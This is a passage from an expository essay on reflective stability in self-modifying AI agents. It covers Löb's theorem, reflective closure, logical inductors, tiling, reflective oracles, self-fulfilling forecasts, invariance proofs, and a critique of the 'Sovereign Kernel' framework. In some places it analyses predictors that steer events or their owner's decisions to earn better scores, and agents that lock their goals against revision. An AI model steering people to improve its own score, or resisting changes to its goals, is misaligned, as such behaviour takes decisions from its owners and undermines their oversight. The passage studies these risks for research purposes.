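Mathematicians face a similar gap between accepting a theory and proving that it is sound. Most people who accept Peano arithmetic believe that everything it proves is true, but Löb's theorem shows that arithmetic can't prove this in general. Feferman's term "reflective closure" comes from *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), where he asked what else accepting arithmetic commits them to.

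One way to find these commitments is to add the claim that T is sound, then the claim that the enlarged theory is sound, and so on. The chain from T₀ to T₃ begins like this, and infinite ordinals, which come after all the counting numbers, can extend it past every finite stage. But someone has to decide which ordinals to use, and accepting arithmetic doesn't obviously settle that.

Feferman's construction instead adds a notion of truth that can apply to sentences about truth. "A and B" is true if both A and B are true, and false if either is false. "Not A" is true if A is false. The sentence "A is true" is true if A is true, and false if A is false. Not every sentence has to be true or false, so the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", can be neither.

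With these axioms, we can prove that T is sound. Each axiom of T is true and each rule of proof preserves truth, so by induction on the length of the proof, everything T proves is true. The induction works because Feferman also extends arithmetic's principle of induction to statements that use the new notion of truth.

The closure is much stronger than arithmetic. Logicians measure its strength by comparing it with *ramified analysis*, a hierarchy of theories in which one may define new sets of numbers only from sets at earlier levels. The basic closure of Peano arithmetic matches the levels below ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Feferman also defined a stronger version, in which principles such as induction apply to any notion one later accepts. It matches the levels below a much larger ordinal, Γ₀. Many logicians take Γ₀ as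 the limit of *predicative* mathematics, which never defines a thing by referring to a collection that contains it.

If version 7 reasons in the closure of T and version 8 reasons in T, version 7 can prove that version 8's theory is sound. But if both reason in the closure, Löb's theorem again prevents version 7 from consistently proving this. With the usual axiom that no sentence is both true and false, the closure proves that the liar sentence is not true. That is exactly what the liar sentence means, so the closure proves the liar sentence too. Because the closure proves a sentence that it also proves is not true, it can't consistently prove that everything it proves is true.

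Feferman's closure of a theory T is the set of commitments that come with accepting T. It isn't a condition on how agents change their standards, but it could be used in one. An agent that acts only on proofs in T can't move to the closure, because it can't prove in T that the closure is sound. It could move if its standard also allowed it to adopt those commitments.

Not everyone agrees that accepting a theory creates such a commitment. In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), Walter Dean challenged the view that accepting an arithmetical theory justifies a person in believing that it is sound. He argued that this depends on why the person accepts the theory, and that those reasons may not justify believing that it is sound.

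### Trust without proof

An agent could instead act on probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem's proof repeatedly combines two proved sentences, A and A → B, to obtain a third, B. This step would fail if □A meant "A has a probability of at least 0.9", because A and A → B could each have a probability of 0.9 while the probability of B was only 0.8.

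Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a probability assignment can describe its own values almost exactly. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists, but doesn't give a practical way to compute one. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

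The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A ticket for a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 0.7 means a probability of 70 per cent. Traders are reasonably fast programs that look for mistakes in the prices and bet against them. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This criterion rules out only prices that are easy to exploit. Demski and colleagues explain that requiring prices nobody can beat would be too strict, because a bookmaker who has done more calculation can always win.

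Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Let Pₙ be its prices on day n, φₙ a sentence it considers that day, and Cₙ the claim that its price for φₙ will be above p on some chosen later day. Leaving aside a slight blurring of the threshold p, the theorem is:

Pₙ(φₙ and Cₙ) ≳ p × Pₙ(Cₙ)

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as n grows. Suppose the archive program assigns an 80 per cent chance to being more than 95 per cent sure by next month that a compression routine is correct. Today it should then assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 to both becoming that sure and the routine being correct. If its prices kept falling noticeably short of this, a trader could repeatedly profit from the difference.

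The theorem doesn't give a day by which the shortfall will be small. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. An agent that must decide on day 50 whether to install a successor can't tell from the theorem whether its trust is justified by then. The theorem also covers only later prices from the same algorithm, not a rewritten algorithm or what a successor will do with its beliefs, so a successor with excellent beliefs and different goals could still destroy the archive.

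### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in the sense that it wouldn't prefer to modify those selves in ways that remove the properties. Tiling is close to reflective stability, but it applies to the agent's whole design, because an argument that one property will last usually depends on others.

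Some ways of making decisions don't tile. Suppose a perfect predictor will toss a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that goes by its current information refuses. But before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in advance as one that pays.

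*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays anyway.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same value. But this agent plans every future response in one calculation, so it isn't relying on trust in a successor. It also has to know everything its successor will do, a requirement the Vingean Principle was meant to avoid.

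Dai's original version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being red, the expected value in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green. It presses red whenever q is above two thirds, although pressing green twice would be better. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself as one that chooses whole policies.

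The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers agents that choose one action at a time, but it assumes that coordination failures of this kind don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification fixes exactly one later response, which can't itself be a self-modification. Suppose version 7 considers hard-coding version 8's response to a fire alarm. If version 7 expects version 8's choice when the alarm sounds to be at least as good as the best response it could hard-code, it gains nothing by hard-coding one. Version 7 needs to know how version 8 chooses, but it doesn't need to know which response version 8 will choose.

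The weak point is version 7's expectation that version 8 will choose at least as well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *Faith in Joint Argmax* and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean Principle and regard their results as preliminary sketches.

A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the estimate to be wrong. If it is too low by up to ε, the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. The agent becomes fully trusting only if ε shrinks to zero for all the available modifications together as the agent learns. The result limits the error in one decision but doesn't show how errors build up over many successors. In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that made small errors in choosing actions could eventually lose everything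 it had left to gain.

### Does rewriting oneself require a self-description?

A proof about a successor usually starts from the successor's code, and an agent that wants to install a modified copy of itself needs access to its own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines a system as having *complete directed self-modification* if it can work out and carry out any prescribed edit to any part of its source code, leave the rest unchanged, and keep the same ability afterwards. According to the paper's theorem, any finite system with this ability must contain a description of its whole working part and an interpreter that can read and expand the description.

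The theorem has two hypotheses. *Self-containment* means that nobody outside the system supplies any of its code. *Directedness* means that the system computes each modification from its current source code and any inputs it receives. Random damage and edits by a technician don't count, but the system may use an external reward signal to decide which edits to make.

The proof begins with an edit that changes nothing, which requires the system to output its entire source code as its successor. But a finite text can't contain a literal copy of itself as a proper part. The system must therefore store a description of its working part and use the description twice, once to rebuild that part and once as text to copy. Programs that print their own source code work this way, as do John von Neumann's designs for self-reproducing machines.

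Read literally, the definition is impossible to satisfy, because one could prescribe an edit that erases the part of the system that does the editing, and the system could then make no further edits. So the theorem must be restricted to edits that leave the editor working. The first step of the proof also assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete successor. But a program that edits itself in place can overwrite one block on a disk and leave the others unchanged without reading them.

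Self-containment excludes many ordinary programs too. If the archive program reads its own source file through the operating system, it gets its code from outside and needs no internal description. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a program isn't fully autonomous. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that a system must contain a self-description to rewrite itself in practice.

A complete self-description also doesn't tell an agent whether a rewrite is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance, if some programs meet it and others don't. Their design avoids this problem and the Löbian obstacle by simulating a candidate for a limited number of steps and judging what it does. Version 7 could test version 8 this way for a million steps and still miss an erasure that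 version 8 would carry out on the next step.

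## What does a fixed-point or invariance argument prove?

Testing a successor for a million steps covers only those steps. Fixed-point and invariance arguments try to cover the rest by reasoning. A fixed-point argument finds a state that a process would leave unchanged, such as a standard that would choose to keep itself. An invariance argument shows that no permitted step can destroy some property. Either kind can be perfectly valid and still prove much less than its conclusion suggests. Four questions help to show how much it proves:

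1. Which function, or which set of steps, is the argument about?
2. Does a fixed point exist? For an invariant, does the property hold at the start, and does every permitted step preserve it?
3. Is there only one?
4. Does the process reach it, and stay there after a small disturbance?

A fixed point can exist without being stable. The functions f(x) = x/2 + 1 and f(x) = 2x − 2 both have 2 as their only fixed point. If we start at 2.1 and apply the first function repeatedly, we get 2.05, 2.025, 2.0125, because each step halves the distance to 2. The second function doubles the distance, so we get 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.6, moving further from 2 each time. A process that follows the second function stays at 2 only if it starts at exactly 2. For any smooth function, a fixed point attracts nearby values if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is steeper.

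In borderline cases, a process may neither approach a fixed point nor move away from it. For example, f(x) = 1 − x has a fixed point at ½, but a process that starts at 0.6 alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. With f(x) = x, every number is a fixed point, and none attracts the others.

Goal preservation looks much like f(x) = x, where f maps an agent's goals to the goals it would choose for its successor. Gandhi and the murderer each refuse the pill that would change their goals, so both sets of goals are fixed points. A slightly wrong set of goals is a fixed point too, which fits Tětek and colleagues' finding that their bound on the resulting loss doesn't grow with time. Showing that an agent would keep its goals therefore gives no reason to prefer them to other goals it would also have kept if it had started with those.

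### When does a fixed point have to exist?

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether it is possible to publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters read it. A low estimate might win a candidate sympathy votes, and a high one might attract votes from people who like to back a winner. Reaber's *Rational Feedback* recounts that Herbert Simon answered the same year with *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*. By this theorem, every continuous function that maps a compact, convex region of ordinary space into itself has at least one fixed point. A compact region is bounded and includes its edges, and a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

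For a single probability, we can show that a correct forecast exists without advanced mathematics. Suppose that publishing the forecast q makes the true chance of the event f(q). At q = 0 the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at q = 1 it can't be higher. If f has no jumps, then f(q) − q must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1, and publishing that q gives a correct forecast.

There can be no fixed point if the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose the archive program shows its owner the probability that she will approve a release, and she likes to prove it wrong. If she approves whenever the forecast is below ½ and refuses otherwise, the actual probability is 1 for forecasts below ½ and 0 for all others, so no forecast is correct. Reaber studies the same situation with private beliefs and a mind reader, and argues that such dilemmas arise only for idealised agents unlike us.

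One could restore continuity by supposing that the owner can't read the forecast precisely. Her chance of approving might then fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, which makes a forecast of 0.5 correct. But if the program starts at 0.501 and always replaces its forecast with the approval rate it has just observed, its forecasts run 0.501, 0.45, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but this program never reaches it.

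*Kakutani's theorem* handles jumps differently. It replaces the function with a rule that gives each point a *set* of permitted values, and it guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. The region must again be compact and convex, and each set must be non-empty and convex. The rule must also have a *closed graph*, which means that if a sequence of points and permitted values approaches a limit, the limiting value is permitted at the limiting point. Suppose the contrary owner is indifferent when the forecast is exactly ½, and may approve with any probability. Her set at ½ is then the interval from 0 to 1, which contains ½, so ½ is a fixed point. If she had to approve or refuse with certainty, the set would contain only 0 and 1. It would not be convex, and the fixed point would disappear.

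### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other can run into the same difficulty. In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, each might simulate the other simulating it, and so on, so that neither ever finishes. Even with unlimited computing power, they can't both predict correctly, because whatever definite choices they make, the loser would have won by switching.

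Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way out that uses chance. An *oracle*, in computer science, is an imaginary device that a program can consult for an answer it may be unable to compute. Their oracle O answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult O themselves. Given a program M that always returns 0 or 1, and a threshold p, a *reflective* oracle follows these rules:

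- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, at random and with any probability.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is above ½, and returns the oracle's answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1. The program also returns 1 with probability x. If x is above ½, the rules require the oracle to return 1 every time, so x must be 1. If x is below ½, it must be 0. If x is exactly ½, the rules allow any probability, including ½. So 0, ½ and 1 are all self-consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour any of them.

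If the program instead returns the *opposite* of the oracle's answer, it is a version of the liar paradox, and it returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above ½, the program would return 1 with probability below ½, so the oracle would have to return 0 every time, making x = 0. If x were below ½, the oracle would have to return 1 every time, making x = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so only x = ½ is consistent.

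Whether a process reaches these fixed points depends on how it updates. A commenter on *Predictors as agents*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested starting with any oracle and repeatedly moving it 1 per cent of the way towards the correct answers. For the program that copies the oracle, a start at 0.51 leads to 1 and a start at 0.49 leads to 0, so ½ is a repelling fixed point. For the program that contradicts the oracle, the same procedure settles into a narrow band around ½. But if each step moves the oracle all the way to the correct answer, its answer switches between 0 and 1 forever.

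To prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions. They describe a candidate oracle with two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each question. The other gives, for each program, an estimate of the probability that the program returns 1. A rule then says which new lists are permitted, given the old ones:

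- If the estimate for M is above p, the new probability that O(M, p) = 1 must be 1. If the estimate is below p, the new probability must be 0. If they are equal, it may be anything.
- The new estimate for M must agree with the old estimates one step of computation later. If M first tosses a fair coin, for example, its new estimate is the average of the old estimates for the two programs that M could turn into. If M first consults the oracle, the weights come from the oracle's own probabilities.

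If a pair of lists is permitted given itself, the estimates match what the programs do and the answers match the estimates, so the oracle is reflective. Each set of permitted lists is convex because the oracle may answer 1 with any probability when the estimate equals p. The graph is closed because, if a sequence of estimates approaches a value above p, the estimates must eventually be above p, and from then on the rule forces the answer 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a simpler version of this proof that leaves out oracles that are reflective only on some questions.

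An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of their outcomes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that works out both outcomes and returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. On average, this probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent then takes the action O(E, ½). If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75, then E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

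The outcomes may depend on other agents of the same kind. This causes no regress, because each agent consults the oracle once and stops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a *Nash equilibrium* exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, the oracle's answers must lead each player to choose heads half the time.

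Suppose two copies of the archive program must each pick one of two file formats, and each scores 1 if they pick the same format and 0 otherwise. If the other copy picks format 1 with probability s, then format 1 is worth s and format 0 is worth 1 − s. E then returns 1 with probability s, so each copy picks format 1 if the other probably will. This allows three equilibria, each with its own reflective oracle: both pick format 0, both pick format 1, or both choose at random and match only half the time. The copies agree on an equilibrium because they consult the same oracle, but the theorem doesn't explain how two separately built agents would come to share an oracle, or why it would be one that makes them always match.

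Kakutani's theorem proves that the full oracle exists but doesn't show how to construct it. For a finite set of questions about programs that make a limited number of oracle calls, all on questions in that set, the paper shows how to translate the questions into an ordinary game. Any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game then finds suitable answers.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

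Christiano and colleagues' 2013 result on self-describing probabilities uses the same theorem. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate, because one could use that predicate to state the liar paradox. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a loophole that still allows such a language to contain its own probability function.

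Let P assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the natural requirement is that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b if and only if P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. No P can meet this requirement, because there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, P must assign probability 1 to that statement and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 1", so the requirement implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

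Christiano and colleagues require that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P is certain that it does, but they don't require the converse. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain of that and would give G probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of G and would give it probability 1. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3. P is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can't be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that G is false. The announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes P as giving about a 30 per cent chance to P(G) being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to it being a tiny bit over.

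In the proof, the rule maps each probability assignment to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of this kind about the original assignment. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every true statement of this kind about itself.

There can be many such assignments, and some lead to bad decisions. A commenter on the announcement proposed a case where G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.1". Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays 5. Since P(G) is 0.1, option A should be worth 9. Yet there seems to be an acceptable P under which the agent is certain to choose B, and G is more likely true than false in the negligible case that it chooses A. Option A then looks worse than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would.

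A self-consistent assignment P also can't be certain of the general statement that it satisfies the one-way rule, because according to the *Walkthrough*, that certainty leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an impossibility result on the Alignment Forum, gives a stronger limit for a related rule stated inside the system. P can't assign any positive probability to that rule and its own coherence both holding.

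*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) helps to explain the difference between being in such a state and asserting it. It shows that a minimal theory of self-referential probability becomes inconsistent, again through a version of the liar, when we add the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". The contradiction arises because the theory assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves, including consequences of the new axiom. The principle may still be *true* of some probability assignment. An agent could therefore be in a self-consistent state that an outsider can recognise, even though a standard that required certainty about this state would reject it.

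The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues also assign probabilities to their own probabilities, but they refine these probabilities over time instead of starting from a perfectly self-consistent set.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor whose forecasts affect the world is in much the same position as the program that copies the oracle's answer. *Predictors as agents* gives the example of Alice and Bob, colleagues in an AI laboratory who suspect each other of plotting. Bob consults a powerful predictor about Alice, and either of two forecasts would be correct once he had read it. If it forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him.

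The post originally argued that the predictor would choose whichever forecast was easier to get right, and so would act like an agent that prefers predictable worlds. Its author later withdrew the argument. A model that gives the two outcomes probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent will bring them about in those proportions. Its forecast will then be accurate and need no correction, even if one outcome is easier to predict in detail.

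A commenter had already given a numerical counterexample. A program asks the oracle whether it returns 1 with probability above 0.3. It returns 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is yes, and returns 0 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability of a yes, so that the program returns 1 with probability 0.9x. The fixed points at x = 0 and x = 1 are stable, and the one at x = ⅓, where 0.9x equals 0.3, is unstable. Starting at x = 0.5, the program returns 1 with probability 0.45, which is above 0.3, so small corrections push x up to 1. By the squared penalty used earlier for the owner's approvals, the resulting forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09, while the forecast of 0 would have had none. The process settled on the forecast with the worse score because it started above ⅓.

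A predictor that maximises its score might not report a fixed point. If a forecast q makes the true chance of an event 0.2 + 0.6q, the only correct forecast is ½, with an expected penalty of 0.25. But a forecast of 1 raises the true chance to 0.8, and its expected penalty is only 0.2. The scoring rule is proper, so it rewards honesty when forecasts have no effect, yet here it rewards a false claim of certainty. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a remedy, which is to train the predictor to improve its forecast while treating the state of the world as given. Training then doesn't reward the predictor for steering events, and this leads it towards fixed points. In the example, its forecast would move towards ½, because the slope of 0.6 puts the true chance closer to ½ than any other forecast is.

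When several forecasts would be correct, accuracy gives no basis for choosing among them. Reaber calls this the *fixed point selection problem*. Standard Bayesian theory requires a person to update on the evidence, but it doesn't determine which belief to adopt when the evidence is that each of them would make itself true. A special rule such as "pick the fixed point closest to ½" fails when two are equally close. Having only one fixed point doesn't always solve the problem either. Reaber imagines a mind reader who measures someone's belief twice, as x and then y, and sets the chance of the event to the difference between them, |x − y|. A belief that stays the same is correct only if it is 0. But once x = 0, the chance equals y whatever y is, so any second belief would be correct and nothing keeps the person at 0.

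An agent could also choose among fixed points by their consequences. *FixDT* describes fixed-point decision theory, which it credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. In this theory, an agent may adopt only beliefs that would be correct once adopted, and it picks the ones with the highest expected utility. A robot could then move its arm by believing that the arm will move, provided that the motor responds to its beliefs.

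The difficulty is learning which beliefs would be correct. Suppose there is a good fixed point and a bad one, and a false hypothesis always moves the agent halfway to the bad one. Once the agent reaches the bad point, the false hypothesis and the true one give the same forecast, so no observation counts against the false one. The agent never returns to the good point, so it never learns that this point was available. *FixDT* suggests that agents can learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, and the attracting ones may be terrible.

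Its example is a news network that forecasts bank runs. The network reports honestly and, when several forecasts would be accurate, picks the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast, because the reports frighten depositors. A forecast of no runs would be correct, but it is a repelling fixed point, like that of 2x − 2. If the network keeps correcting its forecasts to match what happened, a forecast of 100 runs rises to 105, then about 110, and exceeds 200 after fifteen weeks. Its executives could order reporters to cut every forecast by 10 per cent, but viewers who notice will add the 10 per cent back.

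The archive program could reach a perfect record in a similar way. If its owner often has no firm view about a release and goes along with whatever the program forecasts, then in those cases a forecast of either approval or refusal would come true. The program would get the same score as if it had correctly predicted what she would have done anyway, even though it had in effect made some of her decisions.

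### Invariants and the steps they cover

An invariance argument is a proof by induction. If a property holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it, then it holds after any number of steps. Programmers use this to verify loops. Suppose a program computes ab by setting a total to 0 and a counter to b, then adding a to the total and subtracting 1 from the counter until the counter is 0. The quantity "total + a × counter" starts at ab and stays there, because each step adds a to the first term and subtracts a from the second. When the counter reaches 0, the total must therefore be ab.

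The invariant doesn't show that the counter ever reaches 0. If b is −1, the counter runs through −2, −3 and so on, and the invariant stays true while the program runs forever. Programmers have to prove separately that the loop ends, usually by finding a whole number that falls with every step and can't go below zero. Similarly, an invariant doesn't show that the archive program will ever make its backup, since "a backup is still possible" can remain true every morning while the program keeps postponing it.

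The set of states the program can reach is the smallest fixed point of the function that maps a set of states to the starting state plus everything one permitted step away from the set. An invariant is a property that holds in all of these states. Many properties qualify, including the useless one that every state has, so it is easy to prove that some property is invariant.

An invariance proof covers only the steps it lists. Suppose the archive program may delete a copy of a record only if at least two copies exist. This rule preserves the invariant "every record has at least one copy". But if two routines run at the same time, both may find two copies before either deletes one. If they then delete different copies, the record is lost. The proof treated checking and deleting as a single step, but on the real machine another routine could act between them.

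Self-modification makes the list of steps harder to write, because a program that can rewrite its own checks can change which steps it will later permit. The invariant must then also require that the checks permit only changes that preserve the whole invariant, including this requirement. This is why reflective closure has to cover changes to the standard. Löb's theorem, which itself rests on a self-referential fixed point, also applies here and limits what the program can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent correctly predicts what each successor will do.

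Induction also requires every rewrite to preserve the property. If each one independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so, the property has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

A correct proof can still show that the wrong property is preserved. "Every record exists somewhere" remains true if the archive program encrypts all its records and loses the key. The owner wanted records she could read, and checking the proof's steps would not reveal that the property omits this requirement.

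## Can an agent coherently choose to end its own agency?

Agency itself is an obvious candidate for a property that must survive every rewrite. To choose anything, an agent must be able to represent its options, compare them and act on the result. According to the *constitutive argument*, an agent can't choose to destroy these abilities, because nothing that destroyed them would count as a choice. This argument is meant to hold whatever the agent's goals are, whereas goal preservation depends on what the agent wants.

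McFadzean's framework contains an explicit version, which combines a valid theorem that proves little by itself with an informal argument that would prove much more if it worked.

### The Sovereign Kernel

The *Sovereign Kernel* is the framework's name for the structures an agent needs in order to evaluate changes to itself. The third-party notes on *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* list three components:

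- *Reflective control*: no irreversible self-modification happens without passing through the agent's evaluator, which is the part that judges changes.
- *Diachronic authorship*: the successor is a continuation of the agent that made the judgement.
- *Semantic fidelity*: the agent's standards for interpreting its goals stay within a permitted range. It may replace its whole picture of the world, but it must still be able to notice errors and contradictions in its interpretations.

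The archive program would lose reflective control if a maintenance script could replace its evaluator unchecked. It would lose diachronic authorship if a stranger installed an unrelated program in its place, and semantic fidelity if it began to count erased records as "preserved".

*The Sovereign Kernel*, the essay from a day earlier, lists different components: a sense of being the same chooser over time, the ability to see several futures as one's own possible actions, and the ability to revise how one forms preferences. Because of the last component, the essay holds that no reflective agent can choose to lock its own values permanently. But Omohundro's agents have a strong reason to lock their goals, and a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model could calculate what doing so is worth. Locking one's values forever may be unwise, but an agent that cannot revise its standard for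 comparing options can still compare them.

### The Reflective Stability Theorem

Let S be the set of states an agent can be in and M the set of modifications it might make. If the agent makes modification m in state s, the resulting state is m(s). K(s) is 1 if the kernel is intact in state s, and 0 if it isn't. The agent judges modifications with a *partial* function, which gives some inputs no value, just as 6/0 has no value:

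E : S × M ⇀ ℝ

E(s, m) has no value if K(m(s)) = 0. The *admissible set* contains the modifications that do have a value:

Adm(s) = {m ∈ M : E(s, m) is defined}

The agent chooses the modification in Adm(s) with the highest value. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices are restricted in this way can't author a modification that destroys its kernel. The proof is short:

1. Suppose m would destroy the kernel, so that K(m(s)) = 0.
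2. Then E(s, m) has no value.
3. So m is not in Adm(s).
4. The agent chooses only from Adm(s), so it doesn't choose m.

For example, the archive program considers three rewrites. A faster search routine scores 5 and a better index scores 3. The third would replace the evaluator with a fixed table of responses, which would answer requests a thousand times faster. This rewrite gets no score, however fast it is, so the program installs the search routine.

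Giving the loss of agency a very low score would not rule it out, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. A penalty of minus infinity avoids that problem, but every real action has some small chance of destroying the agent, so every action would have an expected value of minus infinity. The third-party notes on *I.2 — Agency as Semantic Constraint* also call any such score a category error, because it treats the loss of the evaluator as one of the outcomes that the evaluator ranks.

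The proof doesn't depend on what K means. If K(s) = 1 meant that the program's login page is blue, the same four steps would prove that the program can't choose to make it green. The conclusion follows from restricting what the agent may choose, whatever the reason for the restriction.

The notes on *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* concede this. They compare the theorem to *type soundness*, the guarantee that a program that passes its language's checks won't, say, try to multiply a name by a date. They say the hard part is specifying and enforcing K, which means explaining why an agent should leave these modifications out of its ranking and building a machine that does so.

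### Why would losing the kernel have no value?

The essay *The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025) claims more than the formal theorem, concluding that any agent capable of coherent self-modification must preserve its kernel. To judge a modification, an agent must represent the self that would result, connect its present preferences to that self, compare this future with others and apply its criteria. Each step uses the kernel. An agent that considered destroying its kernel would therefore use the kernel to justify removing it, which the essay calls a self-referential impossibility.

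But the agent needs its kernel only until it has made and carried out the decision. It couldn't finish deliberating if it lost its evaluator partway through, but it can remove the evaluator afterward. Similarly, a person can use her telephone to cancel her telephone contract, and an uninstaller can delete itself as its last step.

The third-party *Structural Alignment I — Notes* offer another reason, which is that once the evaluator is gone, no standpoint remains from which to compare that future with others. This would matter if an agent had to judge the future from within it. But people who write wills have preferences about what happens after they die, even though they will no longer have preferences then.

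The archive program can do the same. Suppose it could either run for another fifty years or engrave its records on metal plates and replace itself with a simple door lock. If it expects 90 per cent of the records to survive if it keeps running and 99 per cent if it engraves them, the plates better serve its goal of preserving records. This calculation doesn't require the program to have an evaluator in fifty years.

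Whether the value is undefined depends on how the agent scores the future. A hedonistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step, so if its successor has no utility function, the sum has missing terms and no value. A realistic agent scores every step by its present goals, so its sum is complete. The framework's claim therefore follows naturally only for a hedonistic agent, the kind that would take Gandhi's pill, and a realistic agent would need some other reason to accept the restriction.

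One could instead make the restriction part of the definition of an agent. The framework calls agents that meet this definition *Axions*. According to *Axions as a Type of Agency* (2025), a system that can replace its evaluation machinery and so destroy its kernel is not an Axion, however well it imitates one. No observation could then refute the claim that Axions never choose to destroy their kernels. If the archive program destroyed its kernel tomorrow, we would conclude that it had never been an Axion. This doesn't help the program's owner, who needs to know today whether it is an Axion, because according to the same paper an Axion and a non-Axion can behave identically.

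### Enforcing the restriction

The notes on *I.1 — Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel* distinguish two kinds of reachability. A state is *deliberatively* reachable if the agent can get there by its own authored choices, and *physically* reachable if it can come about in any way. The theorem covers only deliberative reachability, so an intruder could still overwrite the archive program's evaluator, or a hardware fault could corrupt it. The notes treat these as failures of physical security rather than defects in the agent's preferences.

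Some cases are harder to classify. The archive program might turn off the cooling in its server room to save electricity, not realising that its own processor will overheat. It would have chosen the action without recognising it as a change to itself. To keep such actions out of the admissible set, the program has to predict their effects on its kernel correctly.

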